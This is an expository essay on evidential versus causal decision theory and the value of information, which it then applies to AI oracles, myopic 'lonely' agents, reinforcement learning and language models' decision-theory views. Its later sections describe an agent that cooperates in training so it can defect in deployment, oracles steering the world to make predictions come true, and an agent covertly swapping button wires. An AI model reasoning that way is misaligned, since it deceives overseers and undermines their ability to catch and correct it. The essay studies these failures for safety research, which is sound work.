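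The smoking lesion works the same way. Suppose a free test reveals whether the agent has the lesion. Without the test, the evidential agent abstains and expects −10. After the test, smoking gives it no further evidence, so it smokes whatever the result. It then gets −90 with the lesion and 10 without, an average of −40, so the test is worth −30. Under the causal rule, however, which counts only the effects of acts, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, so the agent would benefit from the test because it would smoke instead of abstaining.

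### Good's theorem

These results conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which holds that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s. Let e be what the agent might observe and a an act. The two options are worth:

- Acting now: max over a of Σₑ P(e) × E[U(a) | e]
- Looking first: Σₑ P(e) × max over a of E[U(a) | e]

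An agent that looks before acting can pick the best act for each possible observation, so it does at least as well as an agent that acts now and has to pick one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that sets the best tax regime for each US state instead of imposing one on the whole country.

They also give the example of an even-money $1 bet on a horse. Suppose the horse has a 50% chance of winning, and a free tip is right 80% of the time. Betting without the tip is worth nothing on average, while betting only after a favourable tip is worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30.

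Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof. The agent must know that it will update its beliefs by conditioning and then choose the best act. Looking must not change anything relevant, so the proof doesn't cover checking that a match is dry by lighting it. The proof also relies on a decision theory in which the probabilities of states don't depend on the act.

This last assumption fails for evidential agents. Both formulas use the same P(e), but an evidential agent needs the probability of e *given that it looks* in one and *given that it acts without looking* in the other. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies the equality of these two probabilities as a condition that fails in Newcomb's problem, where the probability of an empty box is 0.01 if the agent takes one box without looking and 0.99 if it looks.

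The mistake can be large. An agent that expects to take one box is 99% sure that the million is there. If it uses that figure in the formula for looking first, it values a look at

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000,

which is $980,000 too much. Pruss (2026) avoids the problem by applying Good's theorem to evidential agents only on the assumption that the case is not like Newcomb's.

Skyrms also uses the failure against the proposal that evidential agents should make only ratifiable decisions. Suppose that reflecting on the decision would break the link between an agent's act and the prediction, and lead the agent to take both boxes. An agent that foresees this may expect to do worse if it reflects. Its own decision rule can then rule out gathering the information that would lead it to the ratifiable choice.

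### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. He proposes that the value someone gives an act now should equal the average of the values they expect to give it later. The evidential agent violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, because it prefers one box but knows it will wish it had taken both, whatever the opaque box turns out to contain.

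A reply, *Desire Reflection*, derives a similar principle for desires from the corresponding principle for beliefs. Under this principle, if you learned that you would rationally come to value an act at x, you should value it at x now. An evidential agent with well-ordered beliefs satisfies this version.

The difference comes from which probabilities are used to take the average. Suppose the agent currently thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. It will value taking one box at $1,000,000 if it sees the money and at nothing if it doesn't. Weighting these values by 0.5 gives $500,000, but the agent now values the act at $990,000. Weighting them by the probabilities given that it takes one box, 0.99 and 0.01, gives $990,000. The principle that Arntzenius defends therefore requires probabilities that don't depend on the act, and an evidentialist can reject that requirement.

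Arntzenius has another example in which information costs the evidential agent money. Mary bets on a series of baseball games that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no further information, she bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70 per game. Now a perfect predictor tells her before each bet whether she will win or lose it. Either way she prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 per game.

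Arntzenius calculates that a causal agent would keep betting on the Yankees. This assumes that the announcement leaves the agent's probability of a Yankees win at 0.9, which is questionable. An agent that knows it will bet on the Yankees and hears that it will lose the bet can infer that the Red Sox will win.

### When causal agents avoid information

Causal agents sometimes refuse free information too. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause. If a symptomatic act could influence the agent's later choices, causal decision theory may recommend against a free observation.

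*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent that must take either a black box or a white box, and may first check whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it expected the agent to check, and otherwise $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't check, it takes the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it checks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this, so it will take the black box. Before checking, it values that at only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so it doesn't check.

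In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would pick without any clue. An agent that gets no clue can expect to get the dollar. If it reads a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, it will follow the note and expect $0.90.

Ahmed and Salow describe a problem that affects both kinds of agent. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 positions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones, but the agent can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave it. If the hand points to 53, the remaining positions are 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. A bet that pays $1 on an even number and costs 60 cents then looks attractive but loses. The same happens at every position, so the agent does better not to look. Influence diagrams exclude this case because, in them, an agent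 that observes a variable learns its exact value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Maher's result implies that this can't hold in every case where looking is symptomatic. Maher also proved that the problem disappears if the agent controls its future choices. In the rain example, an agent that could commit to the white box would lose nothing by checking the weather.

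Ahmed and Salow make a related proposal. They advise people to make their act depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so without giving anything up, rather than to look before they act. People can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place a bet according to a fact they will never find out.

The distinction matters in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the agent could program its choice in advance, and the predictor were 99% accurate about the program. The best program takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. It brings an average of

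0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

which is $10 more than taking one box without looking. Making the choice depend on the contents is therefore worth $10 to the evidential agent, although seeing the contents before choosing costs it $979,000. Programming is safe because the agent could always choose a program that ignores the contents. A predictor that left the box empty for anyone who used a program would remove that guarantee.

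### Two models for one observation

To test for value of information, *Agent Incentives* adds an arrow from X to the decision D. The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, so adding the arrow doesn't require changing any function. The agent can still choose any policy it had before, so value of information can't be negative. The diagram also doesn't represent looking at X as a separate act, so looking can't be a sign of something else.

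For an evidential agent, we need the probability of each act given its hidden causes. This is P(d | h) if the agent doesn't see X and P(d | h, x) if it does. The original probabilities don't determine P(d | h, x). The hidden causes may also influence X differently depending on whether the agent sees X.

Skyrms's experimenter supplied this missing information by saying that the predictor is equally accurate for people who may look. Suppose instead that the predictor considered only what the agent would do with the box closed. The agent would have taken one box, so it finds the million 99% of the time, and then takes both boxes. It now expects $991,000, so looking is worth $1,000. We add the same arrow in both cases, from the contents of the box to the choice, but its value is −$979,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

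A definition for evidential agents must therefore start with two complete models. When there is nothing else to observe, the value of observing X is

Σₓ P′(x) × max over d of E′[U | d, x] − max over d of E[U | d],

where the primes mark the model in which the agent sees X. In that model, P′(x) is the probability of each observation for an agent that looks and then chooses by the evidential rule. The result can be negative, so X matters if the value is anything other than zero. If the decision has no hidden causes and the two models agree about everything else, this formula gives the ordinary value of information.

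### A coin that should be irrelevant

The evidential agent can also respond to something that has no bearing on its outcomes, as a new example shows. Let X be a fair coin toss that the agent sees before deciding whether to smoke. The coin affects whether people smoke, but not the lesion, the pleasure of smoking or the risk of cancer. For instance, it might determine whether a host hands round cigarettes. Smoking is 90% likely if someone has the lesion or X = 1, and 10% likely otherwise.

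If X = 1, people smoke with probability 0.9 whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking is then no evidence about the lesion, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5. If X = 0, smoking is as strong a sign of the lesion as in the original example.

| | Smoke | Abstain | Evidential agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 10 − 50 = −40 | −50 | Smoke |
| X = 0 | 10 − 90 = −80 | −10 | Abstain |

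The evidential agent smokes or abstains depending on how the coin lands. The causal agent values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50 in both cases, so it always smokes.

The example assumes that the agent can't detect its own inclination to smoke. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* similarly describes agents that lack introspection, which blocks the tickle defence.

The graph explains why the agent responds. The path is

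X → D ← L → U,

where D is smoking, L is the lesion and U is utility. D is a collider on this path, so the coin and the lesion are independent until we condition on the act. Among people who smoke, those with X = 0 are more likely to have the lesion, because the coin doesn't explain their smoking. The evidential agent conditions on each act in order to evaluate it, and so opens the path. The causal agent intervenes on D, which removes both arrows into it.

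Seeing the coin also has negative value. Suppose the coin influences behaviour in the same way, but the agent can't see it. The probability of the lesion is then 0.643 given smoking and 0.167 given abstaining. The agent expects −54.3 from smoking and −16.7 from abstaining, so it abstains. If it sees the coin, it expects −40 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −25. Seeing the coin therefore lowers its expected value by 8.3 units, although the coin has nothing to do with cancer.

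As in Newcomb's problem, the cause is a change in the probabilities of the observations. When an agent abstains without seeing the coin, abstaining is evidence that X = 0, which then has probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 for an agent that looks.

| What the agent sees | Choice without seeing it | Choice after seeing it | Expected utility without | Expected utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the opaque box | One box | Both boxes, whatever it sees | $990,000 | $11,000 |
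| Whether it has the lesion | Abstain | Smoke, whatever it sees | −10 | −40 |
| The coin X | Abstain | Smoke only if X = 1 | −16.7 | −25 |

A causal agent with an ordinary influence diagram gains nothing from an observation if it does the same thing whatever it sees. The evidential agent also does the same thing whatever it sees in the box or learns from the lesion test, but in both cases it acts differently than it would have without the observation. An observation can therefore matter to the evidential agent even if the agent doesn't respond to the variable it observes.

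### Revising the observation test

The existing test misses the coin for two reasons. First, an ordinary influence diagram has no arrow from the lesion to smoking, so it has no path from the coin to the lesion. Second, the test counts only utility nodes downstream of the decision, so it would exclude a separate node for harm even if we drew the path.

We therefore have to include the hidden causes of the decision in the graph, and count utility nodes that the decision can't influence. Counting all of them is safe but sometimes too broad. Suppose another coin determines whether the agent gets a bonus of 5 units, regardless of what the agent does, and the bonus has its own utility node. Seeing that coin is useless, but the coin is d-connected to the bonus.

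To exclude such cases, we can leave out any upstream utility node about which the act provides no evidence. The revised test has three steps:

1. Draw one graph in which the agent sees X and one in which it doesn't, and include all hidden causes of the decision in both.
2. Count every utility node that is d-connected to the decision, given the agent's observations, in at least one of the two graphs.
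3. In the graph where the agent sees X, check whether X is d-connected to a counted node, given the decision and the other observations.

Step 2 needs both graphs because of the lesion test. Once the agent knows whether it has the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence about harm, so if we used only the graph in which it sees the lesion, we would leave out the harm node. But seeing the lesion matters because it removes that evidence.

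The revised test always counts utility nodes downstream of the decision. If the agent observes every cause of its decision in both graphs, the test counts no upstream nodes and gives the same answers as the original.

This test covers only what X reveals, so it assumes that the two models otherwise agree. It can't detect a loss that comes from being the kind of agent that looks. In the rain example, the weather affects neither box, so no path from the weather to the money could reveal a loss from checking the weather. An analyst who suspects such a loss should represent looking as a separate decision.

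The graph doesn't show whether an observation will help or hurt either. Take the earlier example in which either the lesion or an allergy causes a cough, and the allergy puts people off smoking. Without noticing the cough, the evidential agent smokes and expects −40. If it can notice a cough, which happens 75% of the time, it abstains after a cough and otherwise smokes, and expects

0.75 × (−52.6) + 0.25 × 10 = −37.

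The agent calculates that it gains 3 units. But two thirds of people who cough have the lesion, and abstaining doesn't change that. People made to follow the same policy would average 0.75 × (−66.7) + 0.25 × 10 = −47.5.

### Chosen responses and hidden causes

The definition of a response incentive needs another change. Under the current definition, a variable has a response incentive if intervening on it changes the decision under every optimal policy. When the graph includes the hidden causes, intervening on the lesion changes how often people smoke from 10% to 90%, but an agent that can't see the lesion has not chosen to respond to it.

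We can separate the two by distinguishing the act the policy prescribes from the act that occurs. The prescribed act depends only on what the agent observes. A variable then has a response incentive if, under every policy optimal by the evidential rule, some intervention on it changes the *prescribed* act. The lesion has no response incentive in the original example, because the policy prescribes abstaining with or without it. The coin has one, because the policy prescribes smoking if X = 1 and abstaining if X = 0.

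The graphical test changes in the same way. We count only the utility nodes that are d-connected to the decision given everything the agent actually observes. An observation is requisite if it is d-connected to one of these nodes given the decision and the other observations. A response incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path from it enters the decision through a requisite observation, so a path that enters by an arrow from a hidden cause doesn't qualify.

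The proof that this test is sound has three steps, and assumes that every act has positive probability:

1. A utility node that we don't count is independent of the act given the observations. It adds the same expected amount to every act, so it can't affect which act is best.
2. The counted nodes are independent of the nonrequisite observations, given the act and the requisite observations. The best act therefore depends only on the requisite observations, and an agent that always breaks ties in the same way can ignore the rest.
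3. If no directed path leads from a variable to a requisite observation, an intervention on the variable can't change any of these observations. The prescribed act therefore stays the same.

We must keep all the arrows into the decision when we check d-connection. In the original test, an analyst can delete the arrow from an observation that a policy ignores. When the act is evidence, that arrow may also represent an influence on behaviour that determines what the act reveals.

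The coin example shows that the graph X → D ← L → U admits a response incentive on X. Proving the test complete would require a similar model for every graph that passes it, which remains to be done.

In the cough example, the allergy influences the act in two ways. It puts people off smoking directly, which isn't a response that the policy chooses. It also causes a cough, and the policy prescribes abstaining when the agent notices one. The allergy therefore has a response incentive through the cough, as does the lesion. If the agent stopped noticing the cough, both incentives would disappear, but people with the allergy would still smoke less.

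## What the difference means for AI systems

Many copies of an AI system can run at once, and their shared training makes their answers correlated even if no copy influences another. A design that looks safe for a causal agent may therefore not be safe for an evidential one.

### A system that answers questions

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed a system that answers questions about the future and earns a reward for being right. If people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence, and the prediction may cause the bankruptcy. The graph contains a path from the answer to the world state to the reward, so the system can have an incentive to make its predictions come true.

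Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, a biased coin selects one of two modes:

- **Read mode:** People read the answer, but the reward is 0 whatever happens.
- **Reward mode:** Nobody reads the answer. Once the truth comes out, a machine compares the answer with it and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

In read mode, no arrow leads into the reward, and in reward mode, no arrow leads from the answer to the world state. Neither graph therefore has a directed path from the answer through the world state to the reward, so the system can never increase its reward by influencing the world.

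Now suppose another company runs a system with the same training, and people read that system's answer. In reward mode, the first system's graph contains the path

answer ← shared training → other answer → world state → reward.

No directed path leads from the first answer to the world state, so by the existing test there is still no control incentive. But the world state now meets both conditions for an evidential control incentive, because the path through the shared training is open unless the system observes something that blocks it, and an arrow leads from the world state to the reward. For an evidential system, the 2019 verdict therefore depends on its answers being uncorrelated with those of similar systems, given what it observes.

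Using one coin toss for all the systems would remove this path, because nobody would read any of the answers in reward mode. But the companies would have to cooperate, and people could still read similar answers from other occasions. Rubi and Johannes expect in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that even a single operator would ask an important question repeatedly in different words. The answers people had already read could then affect the outcome that determines the reward for a hidden answer.

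They also describe two companies that ask their oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own prediction but knows that people will read the other's. The two predictions are stable only at a fixed point, where they come true when people act on them. The oracles can reach a fixed point even if both are causal agents, because each has to predict the effects of the other's answer.

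The decision rule matters if there is more than one fixed point. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, an event has an 80% chance if the oracle announces 80%, and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. Suppose the oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The expected score is −0.50 at the 80% fixed point and −0.61 at the 30% one, because the outcome is easier to predict at 80%.

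Suppose also that two identical oracles face this choice, and each one's hidden answer matches the answer people read from the other. A causal oracle that expects the other to announce 30% does best by answering 30% too. An evidential oracle treats its own answer as evidence of the other's, so it prefers 80%, the answer that goes with the more predictable future, whether or not that future is better for anyone.

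### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

One proposal is to build systems with a decision theory that leaves out such considerations. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes "lonely" causal decision theory, in which an agent assumes that its act can't affect what any other agent decides. It would then see no point in deceiving anybody. The agent chooses in four steps:

1. It starts with a causal graph that marks the decisions of all agents, including its own future decisions.
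2. On every directed path from its present decision to another decision, it deletes the last arrow.
3. It replaces the missing influence with an average over its own possible acts, using fixed probabilities for them.
4. It finds the best act in the altered graph and carries it out in the real world.

For example, if a person's response h depends on the agent's act d, the altered graph uses

P(h) = Σ_d p(d) × P(h | d),

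where p(d) is the fixed probability of each act. The person's response then has the same probability whatever the agent does.

One of the proposal's test problems represents a system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 unit and ends the game, while cooperating lets the agent continue. Defecting in deployment earns 4 units, and cooperating at the last step earns nothing.

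With one training step and one deployment step, an agent that defects with probability p expects a payoff of p + 4p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.625, so an agent that plans ahead would cooperate in training 37.5% of the time. The lonely agent thinks its act makes no difference in training, because the overseer is another agent. It therefore considers only deployment and always defects, which lets the overseer discover the problem in training.

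In a comment, Koen Holtman translated the proposal into causal influence diagrams. The agent has an accurate diagram of the world and a planning diagram with some arrows removed. It chooses its act using the planning diagram, but the act takes effect in the real world. Deleting the arrows removes the instrumental control incentive on other agents' decisions. Holtman also compared the lonely agent, which breaks the last link in the chain from an answer to human decisions, with the counterfactual oracle, which breaks the first.

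Deleting these arrows would not be enough for an evidential agent. In the example with two question-answering systems, no arrow leads from one answer to the other, so there is nothing to delete, but the path through the systems' shared training remains. The lonely agent ignores this path only because it also follows the causal rule. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but they note that a capable evidential oracle could give the same answers as a causal one on every training example.

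### Objections to the lonely agent

The proposal has a drawback, because an agent that thinks it can't influence people has no reason to ask someone to open a door. Holtman pointed out that if a person supplies the reward, every policy looks equally good to the agent. The design works better if a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders.

A commenter raised a less obvious objection. Suppose the agent can either make small talk with someone flying a kite or burn the kite. It starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it will burn the kite, and so a 90% chance that the person can keep flying it. When the agent considers burning the kite, it has to keep this 90% figure, even though the kite no longer exists in its model. Holtman imagined the person miming the movements with no kite on the string. The calculation still produces a score for each act, but the scores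 may be meaningless.

One defender of the proposal accepted this inconsistency because it arises only when the agent chooses, and the agent can still learn about the world from an accurate model. The commenter replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume that deletion wouldn't change how its future self behaved.

The agent can also manipulate the results of a decision without influencing the decision. If a person is about to press one of two buttons, the agent can swap the buttons' wires. The proposal's defenders answered that the agent would have no reason to hide such manipulation, because it wouldn't expect hiding it to affect anybody. An overseer could therefore notice and correct it in training, but might correct only the cases that were easy to notice.

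Finally, the agent has to recognise which parts of its model are agents. If it represents a person as a collection of nerve cells, none of which is an agent, it won't delete the arrows and may deceive that person. The design is meant mainly for simulating people, which doesn't require the agent to influence anyone. Even then, somebody has to make sure a trained system follows the chosen decision theory.

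### What rewards teach

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts and learns from the rewards. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when the rewards also depend on the system's policy (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*). In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so the trial may favour careful driving. But if they learn that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting in front.

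In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the system takes one box, and it predicts one-boxing with probability p.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

The policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But a system that learns the value of each act finds that taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one. It shifts towards taking both, and its average reward falls to 5.

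This is why such systems can settle only on ratifiable policies. The proof by Bell and colleagues assumes that a system's estimates become accurate and that the system increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. A system that explores too little could still settle on taking one box, because it might never learn what taking both would earn.

Some systems never settle on any policy. In one version of Death in Damascus, avoiding Death earns 10, and always choosing the same city earns nothing. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. A system that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimate can't settle on this policy.

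What the system learns depends on how the predictor works. If the prediction matches the actual choice 99% of the time, even when the system chooses at random, taking one box pays far more on average, and the system will learn to do so without any concept of evidence. This may explain an earlier result in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where standard learning systems chose the act with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The paper suggested techniques from causal decision theory for situations where this behavior is undesirable.

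An agent's behaviour also depends on how its reward is assigned. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer, and showed that their behaviour can follow either their own decision theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation. Suppose an overseer uses evidential decision theory to score an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem before the boxes are opened. Taking one box then scores higher, and even a causal agent does so, because its choice causes the score. If the overseer instead waits and scores the agent by the money it received, the causal agent takes both boxes.

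An incentive can therefore exist without affecting what a system learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes three conditions:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than by chance.
- It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

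Because a system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive for other reasons, the paper tests for incentives in environments simple enough that any system should pursue them once revealed. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the experiments showed that training a system to care only about its immediate reward doesn't always remove its incentive to influence the future.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent has an incentive to take one box because doing so consistently earns 10 instead of 5. A system that learns the value of each act separately does not detect this incentive, but a method that compares whole policies would.

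*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a different mistake. Models that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence can treat their own outputs as evidence about hidden facts. One example is the program that prescribes a drug from the records of doctors who could see their patients. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and the doctors gave the drug to 90% of them and 10% of the others. If the program has no other information about a patient and treats its own prescription like a doctor's, it will calculate a 90% chance that the patient is severely ill. The correct figure is still 50%. To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its own outputs as interventions.

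When a model interprets its past outputs, the process resembles evidential reasoning but happens after the act instead of before it. The model can misread those outputs even if it chose none of them for what they would be evidence of.

### Language models' stated views

Today's language models have been trained on text about Newcomb's problem and can name the decision theory they prefer. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test such models. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, they found that models were more likely to take one box if they were better at decision theory or more capable in general.

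The current version of the test, DTBench, has 407 questions about what follows from a given decision theory or situation and 130 about what the model itself favours. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right, according to the research group Epoch AI, which doesn't score the other 130 because they have no objectively correct answers. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. If a model takes one box today, then, misunderstanding the problem is unlikely to be the reason.

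But taking one box doesn't show that a model reasons evidentially, because functional decision theory also recommends this, and a causal agent that chooses its policy before the prediction would do the same. The smoking lesion separates these theories better. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested models from early 2026 and found that they would take one box but also smoke. Functional decision theory recommends this combination, whereas the evidential agent in the standard lesion example abstains. However, an evidential agent would also smoke if it accepted the tickle defence or doubted that the statistics applied to it.

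When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 answers. Most DTBench questions can't distinguish functional from evidential decision theory, so a high "evidential" score could reflect either.

Some questions also measure other attitudes. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* includes a reader's example in which a user asks an assistant to check a machine learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more causally than evidentially. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times when asked whether the assistant must warn the user. The test counts this as a causal answer, but it may only reflect a judgment that the matter wasn't important enough for a warning.

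A model's answer to Newcomb's problem can also depend on the wording. In one test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found in 2025 that every model tested chose one box, but warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

Developers have started to test for such views. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation, alongside tests of honesty and reckless behaviour.

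### Cooperation with copies

A language model's views have practical consequences when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

If the other copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q, so a causal agent defects whatever q is. For an evidential agent, q can depend on its own act. It cooperates if q is more than 0.5 higher given that it cooperates than given that it defects.

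Two copies with the same weights may not meet this condition. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and each copy has its own source of randomness. If a copy knows that its weights lead it to cooperate 70% of the time in this situation, then q is 0.7 whatever it does, and even the evidential agent defects. In graph terms, the weights are the common cause of both acts, and knowing their effect blocks the path between them. The evidential agent has a reason to cooperate only if it is unsure how copies like itself behave.

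In 2026, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of this game. For each version, they generated a group of 16 responses and scored each by how well its choice did on average against the others. They reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

If a share c of a large group cooperates, a cooperating response scores 2c − 1 and a defecting response scores 2c. Defecting always scores 1 point more, so training favours it. But the group's average score is c, which is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. As in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the system learns the act that scores higher under any given policy, and so ends up with a worse policy.

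The training also changed the model's stated views. When asked which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose causal decision theory as before. On the 130 DTBench questions about its own views, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. It called cooperation with a copy irrational in 18 of 20 answers after training, up from none of 20 before.

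The experiment shows that training against copies can make a model more sympathetic to causal decision theory, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does this. The researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to find, and developers are unlikely to train models on so many prisoner's dilemmas between copies. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker.

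Cooperation with a copy also doesn't show which rule the model followed. A model may cooperate because it likes cooperation, or because its training data describe cooperating with a copy as the clever answer. A better test would keep the payoffs the same and vary only the correlation. The partner would be a copy of the model in half the games and an unrelated program that cooperated equally often overall in the rest, and the model would know this. A causal agent would defect in both halves. An evidential agent would cooperate only with the copy, if it thought their choices were closely enough linked. A model that simply liked cooperating would probably cooperate with both.
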